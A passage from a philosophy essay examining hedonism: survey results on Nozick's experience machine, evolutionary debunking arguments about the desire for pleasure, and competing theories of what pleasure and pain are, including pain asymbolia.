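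The Monaco case is more revealing because a millionaire's life there would presumably be both pleasant and real. Caring only about pleasure would give the students little reason to stay in the machine, and caring about reality would give them a reason to leave. Yet half of them stayed, so something other than pleasure or reality seems to have kept them there. The philosopher Basil Smith gave a more varied group in two countries a similar choice about an unfamiliar real life, and 71 per cent preferred to stay.

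This may not be a bias. *Experience machine experiments* reports Smith's suggestion that people may be trying to keep their existing relationships, and that this could be rational. A student who stays in the machine to avoid losing everyone she knows has a reason beyond fear of change. Kawall's example of leaving home forever for a happier life supports the same point. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks status quo bias undermines Nozick's interpretation, and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

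In either case, the finding gives little support to the view that people want only pleasure. If a woman keeps the life she knows when offered a more pleasant one, she is acting on something besides the pleasure she expects, perhaps habit, loyalty to her friends or fear of the unknown. The reversed scenarios make it harder to say that she wants *reality*, but they don't refute the broader claim that people care about more than how their lives feel.

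An earlier survey by Weijers of first-year students at Victoria University of Wellington gives some idea of how much the status quo affects choices made for somebody else. About 60 per cent of 124 students thought Boris should connect when his past was divided between the two kinds of life, compared with 48 per cent of 93 students when it was not. A gap of that size in that direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the effect is probably real but fairly small.

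If everyone thought that only pleasure was good for a person, nearly everyone should have sent Boris into the machine, where he would be far happier. About 45 per cent would not, although he was a stranger and had already spent half his life there. The majority who would send him need not be hedonists, because, as Rowland points out, someone can think reality is good for people and still think that a great deal of pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's students would also fit that description, since many more of them stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco. Weijers cautiously concluded that his scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states count.

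Unlike someone in the machine, a person who takes the pill still sees her real friends and does her real job, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. She gives up feelings that fit her situation but keeps her contact with the world. The finding that 53 per cent would take the pill suggests that many people who refuse the machine do not object to artificial pleasure as such.

### Two lives that feel the same

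In all these cases, a person who chooses reality may be giving up pleasure, leaving one life for another, or both. Lin avoids this problem by comparing two lives that are exactly alike from the inside, without asking anyone to choose between them. One person really writes novels and has friends, and the other has the same experiences in a machine. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) presents the case as one in which nobody cares about the second person or depends on him, so he is not letting anyone down.

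Lin argues that the first person is better off. If hedonism were true, the two would be equally well off, because they feel the same pleasures and pains. So hedonism is false. A hedonist might object that this begs the question, since nobody who accepts hedonism will accept the first premise. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument cannot all be true unless the conclusion is. He needs people to have some reason to think the first person better off before they have made up their minds about hedonism. He claims only that the argument gives some reason to reject hedonism.

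Nozick had described a version without a machine. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics and his friends pretend to admire it and laugh at him behind his back. His wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out, and feels as happy as if it were all genuine. Few people would want this life for their children. But it is hard to think about the man without imagining the day he learns the truth, even though the story says he never does. Kawall suspects that people's intuitions about such cases depend on picturing what the person *would* feel.

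Rowland gave a version of this comparison to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In his version of the Boris story, half of Boris's best experiences had come from real life and half from the machine, and both futures would be equally long and happy. Seventy-three people said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

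Buscicchi objects that this choice has a *freebie problem*, meaning that its set-up makes it irrational to pick one of the options. Suppose that each life contains 100 units of pleasure. A man is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure is good for people, but he gives a 5 per cent chance to the view that contact with reality would add another 20. He should expect the real life to be worth

100 + 0.05 × 20 = 101

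and the machine to be worth 100. He should therefore pick reality for Boris, although he is almost sure that it makes no difference. Any chance above zero would have the same result, provided he gives no comparable chance to the view that reality is bad for people. In Nozick's original offer, reality has a price. If the machine provided 150 units of pleasure, the same man should choose the machine, and a refusal would show that he gave reality a good deal more weight than this.

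The problem is worse for Rowland because he offered no third box for people who thought the two lives were equally good. He answers that when he asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said it made no difference. He also expects that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the boxes. The freebie problem undermines this second answer, since people who were nearly indifferent would all have picked reality. The written explanations are better evidence, because in most of them people said that reality matters in itself.

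Lin's own version is less vulnerable to this objection. The small chance that reality has value gives the 95 per cent hedonist a reason to *choose* the real life, but not to believe that it is better. If asked which of Lin's two people was better off, he should say that they were probably equal. People who say that the first is better off are therefore disagreeing with hedonism, not just allowing for the chance that reality has value.

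They might still disagree for the wrong reasons. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement interferes, because the first person contributes something to the world and the second does not. Silverstein could also say that a learned dislike of deception affects this judgement as much as the original choice. But nobody in this comparison is leaving home, worrying about the equipment or giving up pleasure, so a hedonist has fewer ways to explain the judgement.

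### Offering the machine twice

According to the argument from origins, people now want more than pleasure, so the argument does not imply that they will accept Nozick's offer. The man at sixty would presumably refuse if accepting meant leaving his real money behind.

Suppose Clara is offered the experience machine and refuses, because the Tom in the machine would not be Tom and the chemistry she learned there might not be true. Now suppose that her concern for Tom and her curiosity grew out of pleasure, and that a wide origin filter removes them along with every other desire of that kind. If the hedonic residue is all she has left, she will accept a second offer at once. Her earlier refusal gives no reason to doubt this, but her acceptance would not show that the machine is good for her, since the filter has removed every desire that could have made her hesitate.

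A refusal would count against premise 1 if the desire behind it had come from somewhere other than pleasure. In the surveys, people report what they would choose and why, but not how they came to care about it, and most could not say. A refusal bears on premise 2 a little more directly. Silverstein admits that once his readers have heard his explanation, "our experience machine intuitions do not disappear". If so, the desire for reality can persist after a person learns where it came from, and anyone who wanted to be rid of it would have to do something more.

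The comparison of identical lives bears on step 5, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself for a person. Someone could accept that only hedonic desires would remain after filtering and still judge that the person with real friends is better off.

Nozick's machine simulates novels and friendships because people want those things. After the filter, Clara would care about them only as sources of pleasure, so a device that supplied pleasure with no simulated world would suit her just as well. Inglis (2021), as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gave a constant high like heroin's. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should try to bring about. Moral objections may have affected the answers, since the question is about everyone's future, and some people may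 have imagined the high as boring or disgusting. The respondents were also judging it with all their acquired desires in place, as Clara did the first time.

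## Why should pleasure itself survive the filter?

After filtering, Clara kept her desire for pleasure and her aversion to suffering. According to Premise 3, these two pass the test that the others failed. But pleasure and pain also have a history, which goes back further than any person's.

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette describes how Paul Brand spent years trying to build a substitute for pain. His patients had leprosy and could not feel pain in their hands and feet, so he gave them gloves and socks with sensors that signalled when they were hurting themselves. The patients noticed the signals but carried on with what they were doing. Brand and his colleagues then tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched it off.

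Pain protects fingers and toes, and animals presumably evolved to hate it for reasons like that. Pleasure likewise draws them towards food and mates. Brand's patients therefore look rather like the man at sixty with his money. Avoiding pain was useful because it prevented injury, but they kept avoiding it even when doing so risked injury. If a desire should go because its object first mattered as a means to something else, it seems that the aversion to pain should go along with the love of money.

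Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes a similar *parity objection* to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They had argued in a 2012 paper that attitudes favouring ourselves and our relatives are suspect because evolution explains them, whereas it does not explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. Kahane replies that this belief gives no guidance without an account of what is good for people, and that the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it relished the feeling of its bones breaking. The belief that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God is much harder to explain this way. So a filter that removed evolution's influence might remove hedonism and leave these ascetic and religious views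 in place.

A wide origin filter would also remove the monk's desire for contemplation if he came to love it because it brought him peace. With both filters in place, it is hard to name anything that would remain.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted that evolution may well explain beliefs about well-being, but answered that if no theory of well-being escapes this kind of explanation, none gains an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is so great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because they were brainwashed. They should not resume their argument, because they no longer have a reason to think he is great. Similarly, if the filter removes every desire, that alone gives us no reason to favor pleasure.

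### Whose purposes count?

A hedonist can answer that the filter concerns a person's own means and ends. The man at sixty once wanted money in order to have a room and a holiday, but Brand's patients never avoided pain in order to have descendants. Natural selection has no aims, so people who use contraception are not mistaken about what sex is for. Calling pain a means to survival only means that animals that hated it tended to survive.

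The man wanted money for a reason that no longer applies, but the aversion to pain never depended on a reason of that kind. This difference is a reasonable place to draw a line, and someone with no interest in protecting pleasure might draw it there.

The same is true of Clara's concern for Tom. To remove it, the hedonist needs the wider filter, which also excludes desires that arose through association. But if causes that nobody intended can count against a desire, then natural selection can too.

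The hedonist might count only causes that operate during a person's lifetime. That would remove Clara's concern for Tom and keep her aversion to pain. But suppose two mothers love their children equally, one because she was disposed to from birth and the other because her children delighted her as babies. A lifetime filter would remove only the second mother's love. She can't be faulted for learning what the other was born with, and the only obvious reason to draw the line at birth is that doing so lets pleasure survive the filter.

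The filter may still remove some of what a hedonist wants. Brandt included the desire for one's own happiness among the learned desires that reflection could conceivably weaken. A newborn wants a pain to stop now, but wanting one's life to be pleasant in thirty years requires some idea of the future, and a person may develop that desire because planning ahead has made them more comfortable. If so, the filter would remove it and leave only a desire to feel better at the moment.

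### Did animals hate pain before it was useful?

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by questioning the evolutionary explanation of our belief that pain is bad. He distinguishes this belief from hating pain. An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid injury, so the belief would add little. It might also do harm, by making the animal seek relief when it should be looking after its young. Natural selection therefore probably did not favour the belief directly.

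That is not enough to protect the belief, because a belief can be open to debunking even if selection did not favour it directly, as *Out Of Their Depth?* points out. Bramble agrees that if people believe pain is bad only because they hate it, and hate it only because hating it was useful, evolution undermines the belief. So he needs a different explanation of why people hate pain.

Bramble attributes to Street and Kahane the view that injury has always hurt, and that the animals that hated the feeling survived. He suggests instead that animals may have hated pain from the start, but that injury did not at first cause it. By chance, some animals would then have been born for whom injury was painful, and they would have stayed out of danger and had more offspring. On this account, the usefulness of pain would explain why injury hurts, but not why animals hate pain. Bramble thinks they may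 have hated it because it really is bad.

Bramble also considers whether the hatred of pain and its connection with injury evolved together. A single hated feeling that accompanies many kinds of threat is easier to evolve than a separate aversion to each. He admits that this explanation would debunk the belief that pain is bad, but finds it implausible because any feeling could then have played this role, whereas pain seems *worth* hating in a way that other unwelcome things do not.

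An animal that had evolved to hate a feeling intensely might well find that the feeling seemed worth hating. Bramble replies that many things people want to avoid are not aversive in the way pain is. That is true, but it may show only that pain is a very effective deterrent. Nobody has evidence about whether the hatred came before the feeling seemed worth hating, and Bramble's case depends on how pain seems to the person who has it.

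### Looking inward

A hedonist could also accept the evolutionary story and deny that it matters. In *Because it feels good*, Moen (2012) holds that natural selection explains the function of pleasure and pain without taking away the value of the experiences. This is fair, since a thing can have a function and also be good. But the hedonist still needs evidence that pleasure is good, and the fact that people evolved to want it isn't enough.

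Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, tries to supply that evidence, starting from moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and nobody in the poem thinks the killings worth avenging. People have disagreed as deeply about slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals. Sinhababu assumes that morality is objective, so at least one side of each disagreement is wrong, and widespread disagreement means widespread error.

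He argues that when a subject is this full of error, people should keep only the beliefs that a reliable process produced. Someone who learns that her belief came entirely from wishful thinking, for example, should give it up. Widespread agreement does little to show that a belief was reliably produced. Nearly everyone may think that children should provide for their elderly parents, but this could be because parents have a good deal of influence over what children learn about morality.

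Sinhababu makes an exception for *phenomenal introspection*, attending to what an experience is like. He thinks it is generally reliable, as vision is, although both can go wrong in bad conditions. Just as a person looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, a person resting tired legs in a soft bed can notice that her experience is good. If someone thinks sexual pleasure is bad, Sinhababu attributes that belief to disgust or guilt, which can overpower introspection.

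He also answers the parity objection, arguing that natural selection favoured accurate introspection because animals needed to know what they were experiencing in order to form useful beliefs about their surroundings. The belief that pleasure is good is, he thinks, a by-product of this accurate process, so evolution helped to produce it in a way that gives us reason to trust it.

Sinhababu's test is easier to justify than an origin filter, because coming from an unreliable process is a recognised fault in a belief, but nobody has shown that growing out of pleasure is a fault in a desire. His conclusion is also more cautious, since he says we should doubt, rather than deny, that anything besides pleasure is good. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* uses the same considerations to conclude that pleasure is probably the only good thing. That goes too far without some further reason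 to think that goods are rare, because learning that a belief came from an unreliable process takes away our reason to hold it but doesn't show that it is false.

### Does feeling good show that something is good?

Feeling good is part of what it is like to rest in a soft bed, just as brightness is part of what it is like to see yellow. But the hedonist needs to know that the experience is worth having, which an ascetic could deny while agreeing that the bed feels good.

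Kahane accepts that people can know by introspection that they are in pain and what the pain is like. But he finds it unclear how introspection could also reveal that pain is bad, if its badness is objective and necessary, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold. He also thinks evolution has probably given people a strong disposition to judge pain bad whenever they feel it. A man with toothache may think he is observing the badness of his pain when he is only following this disposition. This is a problem for the by-product answer. Selection for accurate introspection would explain why he is right that his tooth hurts, but his judgement that the hurting is bad may have another source. Carlsmith similarly argues that if the value of pleasure is something over and above pleasure itself, direct acquaintance with pleasure does not give anyone access to that value.

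Sinhababu thinks goodness is pleasure in the way that water is H2O, so there is no extra property. He recognises that this does not settle the matter, since a person can detect water without being able to tell that it is H2O. So he adds a theory of moral feelings. If a woman feels sad for a sad friend, her feeling accurately represents her friend's mood by matching it. He thinks delight represents goodness in a similar way, by sharing its pleasant character. On this theory, we can tell by introspection that pleasure shares this character, and therefore that pleasure is good.

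He postpones defending this theory, but it needs a defence. When a man is delighted that his friend has recovered, his delight seems to be about the recovery, not only about how much better everyone will feel. Anyone who relies on the theory is relying on much more than introspection.

According to Rawlette, being intrinsically good *means* having a certain quality that we find in experience. She imagines a scientist listing the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two qualities that she can describe only as good and bad, and the first is the one Rawlette has in mind. If someone called pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way, Rawlette thinks we would suspect that they were talking about some other feelings. Perhaps we would, but this supports only the claim that pleasure is good in some way. If her definition were right, Clara would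 be misusing words when she said that Tom's welfare was good in itself, and so would most people who have argued about hedonism. It seems more likely that they disagree about what is good.

Street thinks that pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to do whatever would stop it, and that its badness depends on people's attitudes to it. Rawlette replies that patients on morphine who still have the sensation but no longer mind it lack something that people in pain feel. She argues that what they lack cannot just be avoidance or a plan to avoid something, because people can pull away by reflex without feeling pain, and newborns feel pain before they can plan. This is a good reason to think that pain includes an unpleasant feeling, but it does not show that the feeling would be bad regardless of anyone's attitude to it.

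If Street is right, pain is bad because of our attitude toward it, and it would still be bad if that attitude came from evolution. But then Clara's attitude could also make Tom's welfare matter, even if she learned it over dinner.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) later acknowledged part of this difficulty in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. They consider the view that pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, much as sweetness is a particular kind of taste. They say anyone who holds this view must explain why this feeling rather than others is good in itself, and they think the problem needs more work.

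### Where the question stops

Someone might try to show that pleasure is special by asking what things are good for. Money is good for renting a room, the room is good for keeping warm, and being warm feels good. Asking what feeling good is good for seems out of place. In *An Argument for Hedonism*, Moen (2016) argues that the other goods people propose can all be explained as means to pleasure or to the avoidance of pain, so on his view these two are the only places where the questions stop.

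But pain is good for something, since Brand's patients were losing fingers because they couldn't feel it. The hedonist has to reply that he was asking what makes a thing worth having or avoiding, not what it does. Clara can then give the same reply about Tom. Her concern for him may well bring her pleasure, but she would find it just as out of place to be asked what his welfare was good for. *The Elements of Well-Being* sets out a theory on which friendship and knowledge of important matters can benefit a person in themselves, as pleasure does. Someone who holds this theory can agree with everything Moen says about how useful friends are, since a thing can be both useful and good in itself.

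Neither side can make its case just by showing where people stop asking why they want something. The same essay mentions a man who wants to turn on as many radios as possible, for no further reason. Few people would think that turning them on makes his life better. A stopping point shows where a person's reasons end, but someone still has to judge whether what he wants at that point is worth wanting.

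Mill saw that this judgement needs its own support. As Feldblyum explains, Mill thought that nobody could prove an ultimate end by reasoning from something else, and that the only evidence for one was a direct appeal to experience.

If experience shows that pleasure is good, it shows this whether Clara came to care about Tom through pleasant evenings or was born fond of him. The origin filter then only removes pleasure's competitors, and the case for pleasure rests on a separate argument. But a hedonist who defends the desire for pleasure with evidence unconnected to its origin concedes that a suspect origin is not enough to discredit a desire, so Clara may offer the same kind of evidence for knowledge or for Tom's welfare. To rule these out, the hedonist has to show that nothing except pleasure has such support. Sinhababu and Moen both try to show something like this, and neither needs premise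 1 to do it.

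## Is pleasure one thing that could be left over?

A person left with only the hedonic residue would want pleasure, but what she would want depends on what pleasure is. A warm bath, a good joke and a newly solved proof are all pleasant, yet they don't seem to share any sensation. The bath feels warm and heavy, the joke surprises, and the proof may bring hardly any bodily feeling. Philosophers call explaining what makes them all pleasures the *heterogeneity problem*. Many, apparently including Moore, have thought that pleasure is one special sensation. Feldman replies in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that "there simply is no such feeling".

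Suppose Anton learned chess as a boy because his grandfather gave him chocolate whenever they played. Anton is now fifty, his grandfather is long dead, and he loves chess for its own sake. He finds a rook move that wins a difficult endgame, and he is delighted. He first played chess as a means to chocolate, so the former-means filter would remove his love of it. Whether the filter would also remove his delight depends on what that delight consists of.

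### A feeling spread through the experience

Bramble (2013) argues in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* that an experience is pleasant if it contains a distinctive kind of feeling. Bramble thinks this feeling comes in tiny amounts scattered through an experience, each too faint to notice by itself, so Anton would not find it as a separate feeling alongside his thoughts about rooks. Sunbathing and drinking a cold beer seem to have nothing in common because they contain it in different patterns, while an orgasm contains a lot of it at once.

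Bramble's evidence is that people often overlook their own feelings. Daniel Haybron describes someone who has stopped noticing a whining refrigerator. When the noise stops, he realises that he has a headache and that the noise had been making him miserable. Eric Schwitzgebel sincerely denies being angry about washing the dishes, but his wife can see the anger in his face. If people can miss feelings like these, their failure to find a common feeling in baths and proofs does not prove that there isn't one, but it isn't evidence for one either. It is also hard to think of an event that would reveal such a feeling in the way that the silence revealed the man's misery. If introspection is unreliable, that would also be a problem for hedonists who rely on it to show that pleasure is good.

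On Bramble's theory, Anton's delight is a feeling separate from his love of chess, so he could lose the love and keep the feeling. He would no longer care about chess for its own sake, and would swap the game for a bath if the bath gave him more of the feeling. Most people probably picture the hedonic residue this way, as a desire for one feeling that can come from many sources.

The pleasure might still disappear, because losing the desire could remove its cause. If Anton enjoys winning at chess only because he wants to win, as Butler would expect, then winning will give him little pleasure once that desire is gone.

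Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher J. N. Findlay, is that if pleasure were just a quality of experience, as loudness is, it would be an accident that everyone seeks it. Bramble answers, following Irwin Goldstein, that people are drawn to pleasure because they recognise that it is good. But if the feeling and the desire for it are separate, a newborn may have the pleasant feeling several times before it starts to want more. It would then have acquired the desire for pleasure by experiencing pleasure. In the argument, that kind of origin is a reason to discard other desires.

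### Louder and quieter pleasures

Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp are different sounds, but a listener can rank them by loudness, which is not itself a kind of sound. In the same way, hiking, listening to music and reading philosophy can be ranked by how pleasant they are, even though they may differ in every other respect. This pleasantness is known as *hedonic tone*. Roger Crisp prefers a comparison with colour. Nothing about red is bluish, but seeing red and seeing blue are both experiences of colour. He thinks enjoyable experiences are alike in a similar way, because they all feel good.

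Bramble rejects both comparisons. He says that red and blue are alike because people see them both, whereas pleasures don't belong to any one sense. He also says that someone who turns a tune down to zero no longer hears it, but someone who gets bored in the park still has the experience of sitting there. Volume is therefore an imperfect comparison, but pleasantness might instead vary like the colour on a television, which a viewer can turn down until the picture is grey while still watching the same film.

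If so, Anton could not want hedonic tone by itself, just as he could not listen to loudness without a sound. He would have to want pleasant experiences of something, and chess might still provide them. He would still understand the rook move, because the filter removes desires and not skills, but he might not enjoy it. As with Bramble's feeling, the tone could remain without the love of chess, as long as that love did not cause it.

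### Wanting the experience one is having

Heathwood thinks that pleasures have no common feel. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (2007), he proposes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants at that time, for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

The desire must be intrinsic because people can want an unpleasant sensation for what it indicates. Someone cleaning a wound may want the sting of the alcohol because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not pleasant. The desire must also be about the particular sensation. Heathwood imagines wanting to taste Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he loved as a child, and finding them horribly sweet. He wanted a taste of that kind, but he didn't want the taste he was having.

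Anton's delight at his move is not a sensation, so it needs a broader theory. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) holds that to be pleased that something is true is to want it to be true, for its own sake, and to believe that it is. On this view, Anton's delight is just his wanting, for its own sake, to have found a winning move and his believing that he has.

On Heathwood's theory, that desire is part of the delight and not just its cause, so a filter that removed the desire would remove the delight too. The same would be true of most people's pleasure in their friends, their work and their proofs. The remaining pleasures would be those made up of unlearned desires, perhaps including a baby's pleasure in warmth or sweetness.

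Heathwood could reply that wanting to play chess, as Anton does on the bus to work, is different from wanting the experience one is having at the board. The Froot Loops case shows that someone can want a kind of experience in general without wanting the particular one he gets. The reverse also happens, as when Heathwood's wife began massaging his shoulders while he was thinking about something else, and he immediately wanted the sensations he was feeling. So if the filter removed only Anton's general desire, he would never again set out for the chess club, but he might enjoy a game if a friend sat him down at a board.

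On this reply, he keeps his pleasure only if he also keeps his readiness to enjoy chess. At eight he found endgames dull and played for the chocolate. He needed years of rewarding games before he wanted those experiences for their own sake, whereas he would probably have enjoyed a massage the first time. If the filter left this readiness in place, he would enjoy the game with his friend and soon want to play again, so the filter would have achieved very little. If the filter removed the readiness to stop that desire from returning, it would remove the pleasure too.

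Feldman describes a scientist who makes himself dizzy in order to study dizziness. The scientist gradually loses interest in the research but keeps spinning because he has come to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman says the dizziness may still be unpleasant. Heathwood thinks that if the scientist really wants the feeling for itself, then he likes it, and it is pleasant for him. He gives the example of his mother, who finds vindaloo painful but cannot infer from this that her son doesn't enjoy it. If Heathwood is right, the scientist's pleasure exists only because a desire for a means turned into a desire for an end. The former-means filter would remove that desire, leaving him dizzy but without the pleasure.

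A defender of the argument might exempt any desire that is part of a pleasure, since pleasure is what the filter is supposed to leave. That would save Anton's delight, but it would also save many other desires. Clara wants Tom to do well, for his own sake, and often believes that he is doing well. On Heathwood's broader theory, her desire is then part of a pleasure, so it would be exempt, as would most other intrinsic desires whenever people thought they had what they wanted. The filter would then remove hardly anything, whereas without the exemption it leaves only a few unlearned pleasures.

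Keeping a general desire for pleasure would not help Anton much. If Heathwood is right, to want future pleasure is to want experiences that one will want for their own sake while having them. The fewer of those wants Anton has left, the fewer experiences could satisfy his general desire.

### Taking pleasure in things

Feldman also treats pleasure as an attitude, but does not reduce it to desire. On his theory, the basic kind of pleasure is taking pleasure in something being the case. A sensation is pleasant if the person feeling it takes pleasure in feeling it. The theory deals with the heterogeneity problem because someone can take pleasure in a bath, a joke and a proof even if the three don't feel alike. It also allows for pleasure without any pleasant sensation. Heathwood, who accepts that such an attitude exists, gives the example of being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series.

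Anton takes pleasure in having found the move. This attitude is not a desire, so a filter that applies only to desires would not remove it. But he learned to be pleased by chess through the chocolate, just as he learned to want to play. If his desire to play is faulty because it developed from pleasure, a defender has to explain why his pleasure in playing well isn't faulty for the same reason. Otherwise the filter should apply to both, and Anton would again be left with the few things that pleased him from the start.

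Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, raise a problem for both Heathwood and Feldman. They imagine Amy, who has a wonderful day at an amusement park, and a twin whose day feels exactly the same. If pleasure consists in an attitude that need not feel like anything, the twin could lack that attitude and get no pleasure from a day that felt just like Amy's. She could even have the opposite attitude, in which case her day would be miserable.

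In Anton's case, this means the filter could remove all his pleasure in chess without changing how an evening at the board felt to him. That is very hard to believe. An attitude theorist can avoid this conclusion by saying that wanting or liking something always has a feel of its own. But then all pleasures would share a feeling, or at least involve feelings of one family, and the heterogeneity problem would no longer be a reason to prefer attitudes to feelings.

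Bramble's refrigerator case also counts against attitude theories, since a person can hardly want an experience to stop if he is completely unaware of it. Heathwood and Feldman have each answered this objection, but Bramble argues in *Unknown pleasures* (2020) that neither answer works. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), he gives hedonists a further reason to reject attitude theories. He thinks the best motivation for hedonism is that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it changes how their experiences feel. Hedonists can't appeal to that if a person's pleasures can change while everything feels the same.

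These objections make it more likely that pleasure is something felt, which would make it easier to hold that Anton's enjoyment could outlast his love of chess.

### Explaining desire by pleasure

Most people would say that Anton wants to play chess because it is pleasant. Heathwood admits that his theory gives the less intuitive answer, that chess is pleasant because Anton wants to play it. He can say that people want a beer because the taste will be pleasant, but he has to add that for the taste to be pleasant is for them to want it while they are tasting it. Some philosophers instead analyse desire in terms of pleasure.

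Smithies holds in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines that it doesn't happen. The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined rather than in the act of imagining it, since someone can enjoy picturing the murders in a horror film without wanting anyone to die. Smithies refers to imagining something rather than believing it will happen because of cases like that of Charlotte, who wants to see an obscure sport again, but only as long as she doesn't know whether she will get the chance.

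Even if every desire had pleasure in it in this way, that would not by itself support hedonism, because a desire can consist in a readiness to feel pleasure without being a desire for pleasure. Anton's desire would still be a desire for chess. Smithies makes the same point about parents, who can take pleasure in looking after their children without doing it for the pleasure.

The theory does not support premise 1 either. Anton's pleasure in imagining chess would be part of his present love of the game, not an earlier cause of it. Unlike Garson's claim, the theory isn't causal. If Smithies is right, a desire can last only as long as the person is ready to enjoy the thought of its object. But this follows from what a desire is, and doesn't explain how desires begin.

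Without his desire, Anton would no longer enjoy the thought of playing. He might still enjoy playing, because Smithies allows for pleasure without desire. Smithies suggests that some simple animals may have likes and dislikes but no desires, because they cannot imagine things being otherwise. If newborn babies are like this, they feel pleasure before they want it. According to Premise 1, other desires arose from the *desire* for pleasure, but in this case that desire would not have been there at the beginning. A defender could restate the premise so that desires arise from pleasure itself, but would then have to explain why the desire for pleasure does not arise from it too.

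Smithies also has to deny that some strong motives are desires. If a man trudges through the heat to buy beer and takes no pleasure in the thought of the walk, Smithies says he doesn't want to walk, but is willing to for the beer. A defender of premise 1 might dismiss the salt-hungry rats in the same way, by saying that their attraction to salt could be a motive without being a desire. But a filter that removed only desires would leave such motives in place, and they would still affect what a person did.

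The philosopher Peter Carruthers also explains desire in terms of pleasure. In his Brains blog post *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that pleasure represents things as having adaptive value, though not in those terms. When Anton thinks about going to the club, parts of his brain that assess value respond to the imagined evening with some degree of pleasure. That pleasure becomes part of his idea of the evening, and wanting to go consists in representing the evening as pleasant in this way.

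Carruthers objects that desire theories of pleasure leave it unclear how someone could want what he knows he already has. Heathwood answers with the example of a man too stingy to pay for a car wash, who sees his dirty car standing in the rain and says he wants it right where it is. Carruthers also points out that someone who enjoys finishing a nasty job seldom wants the experience to continue. That is a good objection to Brandt, who defined a pleasant experience as one that makes a person want more of it, but Heathwood requires only that the person want the experience while it is happening.

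Carruthers's account comes closer to what the argument from origins needs, because it allows desires to be mistaken. If Anton's desire represents chess as having adaptive value, it may well be mistaken, since forty years of chess have probably done little for his survival or his number of descendants. But the pleasure he feels at the board would then be mistaken too, and so would the pleasure of a second dessert for someone who has already eaten too much. A hedonist who discards desires for this fault would have to discard these pleasures as well.

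### Pain that does not bother people

The hedonic residue also includes an aversion to suffering, which is not quite the same as an aversion to pain. Heathwood imagines a torturer called Tina who is careful never to cause pain. She dresses her victims in itchy wool, makes them sick with rotten food and holds their heads under water. Anyone who objects to causing pain should object to this too, so he concludes that a sensation's unpleasantness is what matters. Itching and nausea can be very unpleasant without being painful, and some pains seem not to be unpleasant.

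Some patients on morphine report that they are in pain but don't mind it. In a post for Oxford's Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, Shriver recalls Daniel Dennett's observation that such reports conflict with two common beliefs, that we mind our pains and that we know when we have them. Some people say similar things after a cingulotomy, a brain operation that surgeons have used to treat the pain of terminal cancer.

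In *A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia*, Price and colleagues (1985) applied heat of 45 to 51 degrees Celsius to subjects for five seconds at a time and had them rate separately how intense and how unpleasant each sensation was. Lower doses of morphine reliably reduced the ratings of unpleasantness but not those of intensity, while the highest dose reduced both. So the unpleasantness of a pain can change without much change in its strength. This is weaker evidence than a pain with no unpleasantness at all would be, because the morphine only reduced the unpleasantness.

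Pain asymbolia seems to be a case of pain without unpleasantness. According to *When Pain Isn't Painful* in The Philosophers' Magazine, psychiatrists Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder discovered this very rare condition in 1928, in adults who had had strokes or brain tumours. They and later researchers pinched patients, pricked them with pins, gave them electric shocks and put their hands in hot and cold water. The patients reported pain, but said it was "nothing" and did not wince. The philosopher Nikola Grahek compared the condition with the effects of morphine, cingulotomy and lobotomy. According to *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concluded that asymbolia was the only clear-cut case of pain that the person feeling it does not find unpleasant.

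Grahek thought that ordinary pain has two parts, a neutral sensation and an unpleasant component, and that asymbolic patients have only the sensation. If so, the aversion to suffering is an aversion to the unpleasant component. Pain asymbolia gives little help in choosing between the two kinds of theory, because both can accept this. Someone who believes in hedonic tone will say that the patients' pain lacks the tone, and Heathwood can say that the patients have no desire for it to stop.

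In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that Grahek has misdescribed these patients. He thinks they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies, so their indifference shows nothing about what pain is like in itself. Their tendency to ignore threats they see or hear fits this reading. Some philosophers combine the two views, holding that because the patients no longer care about their bodies, their pain is not unpleasant.

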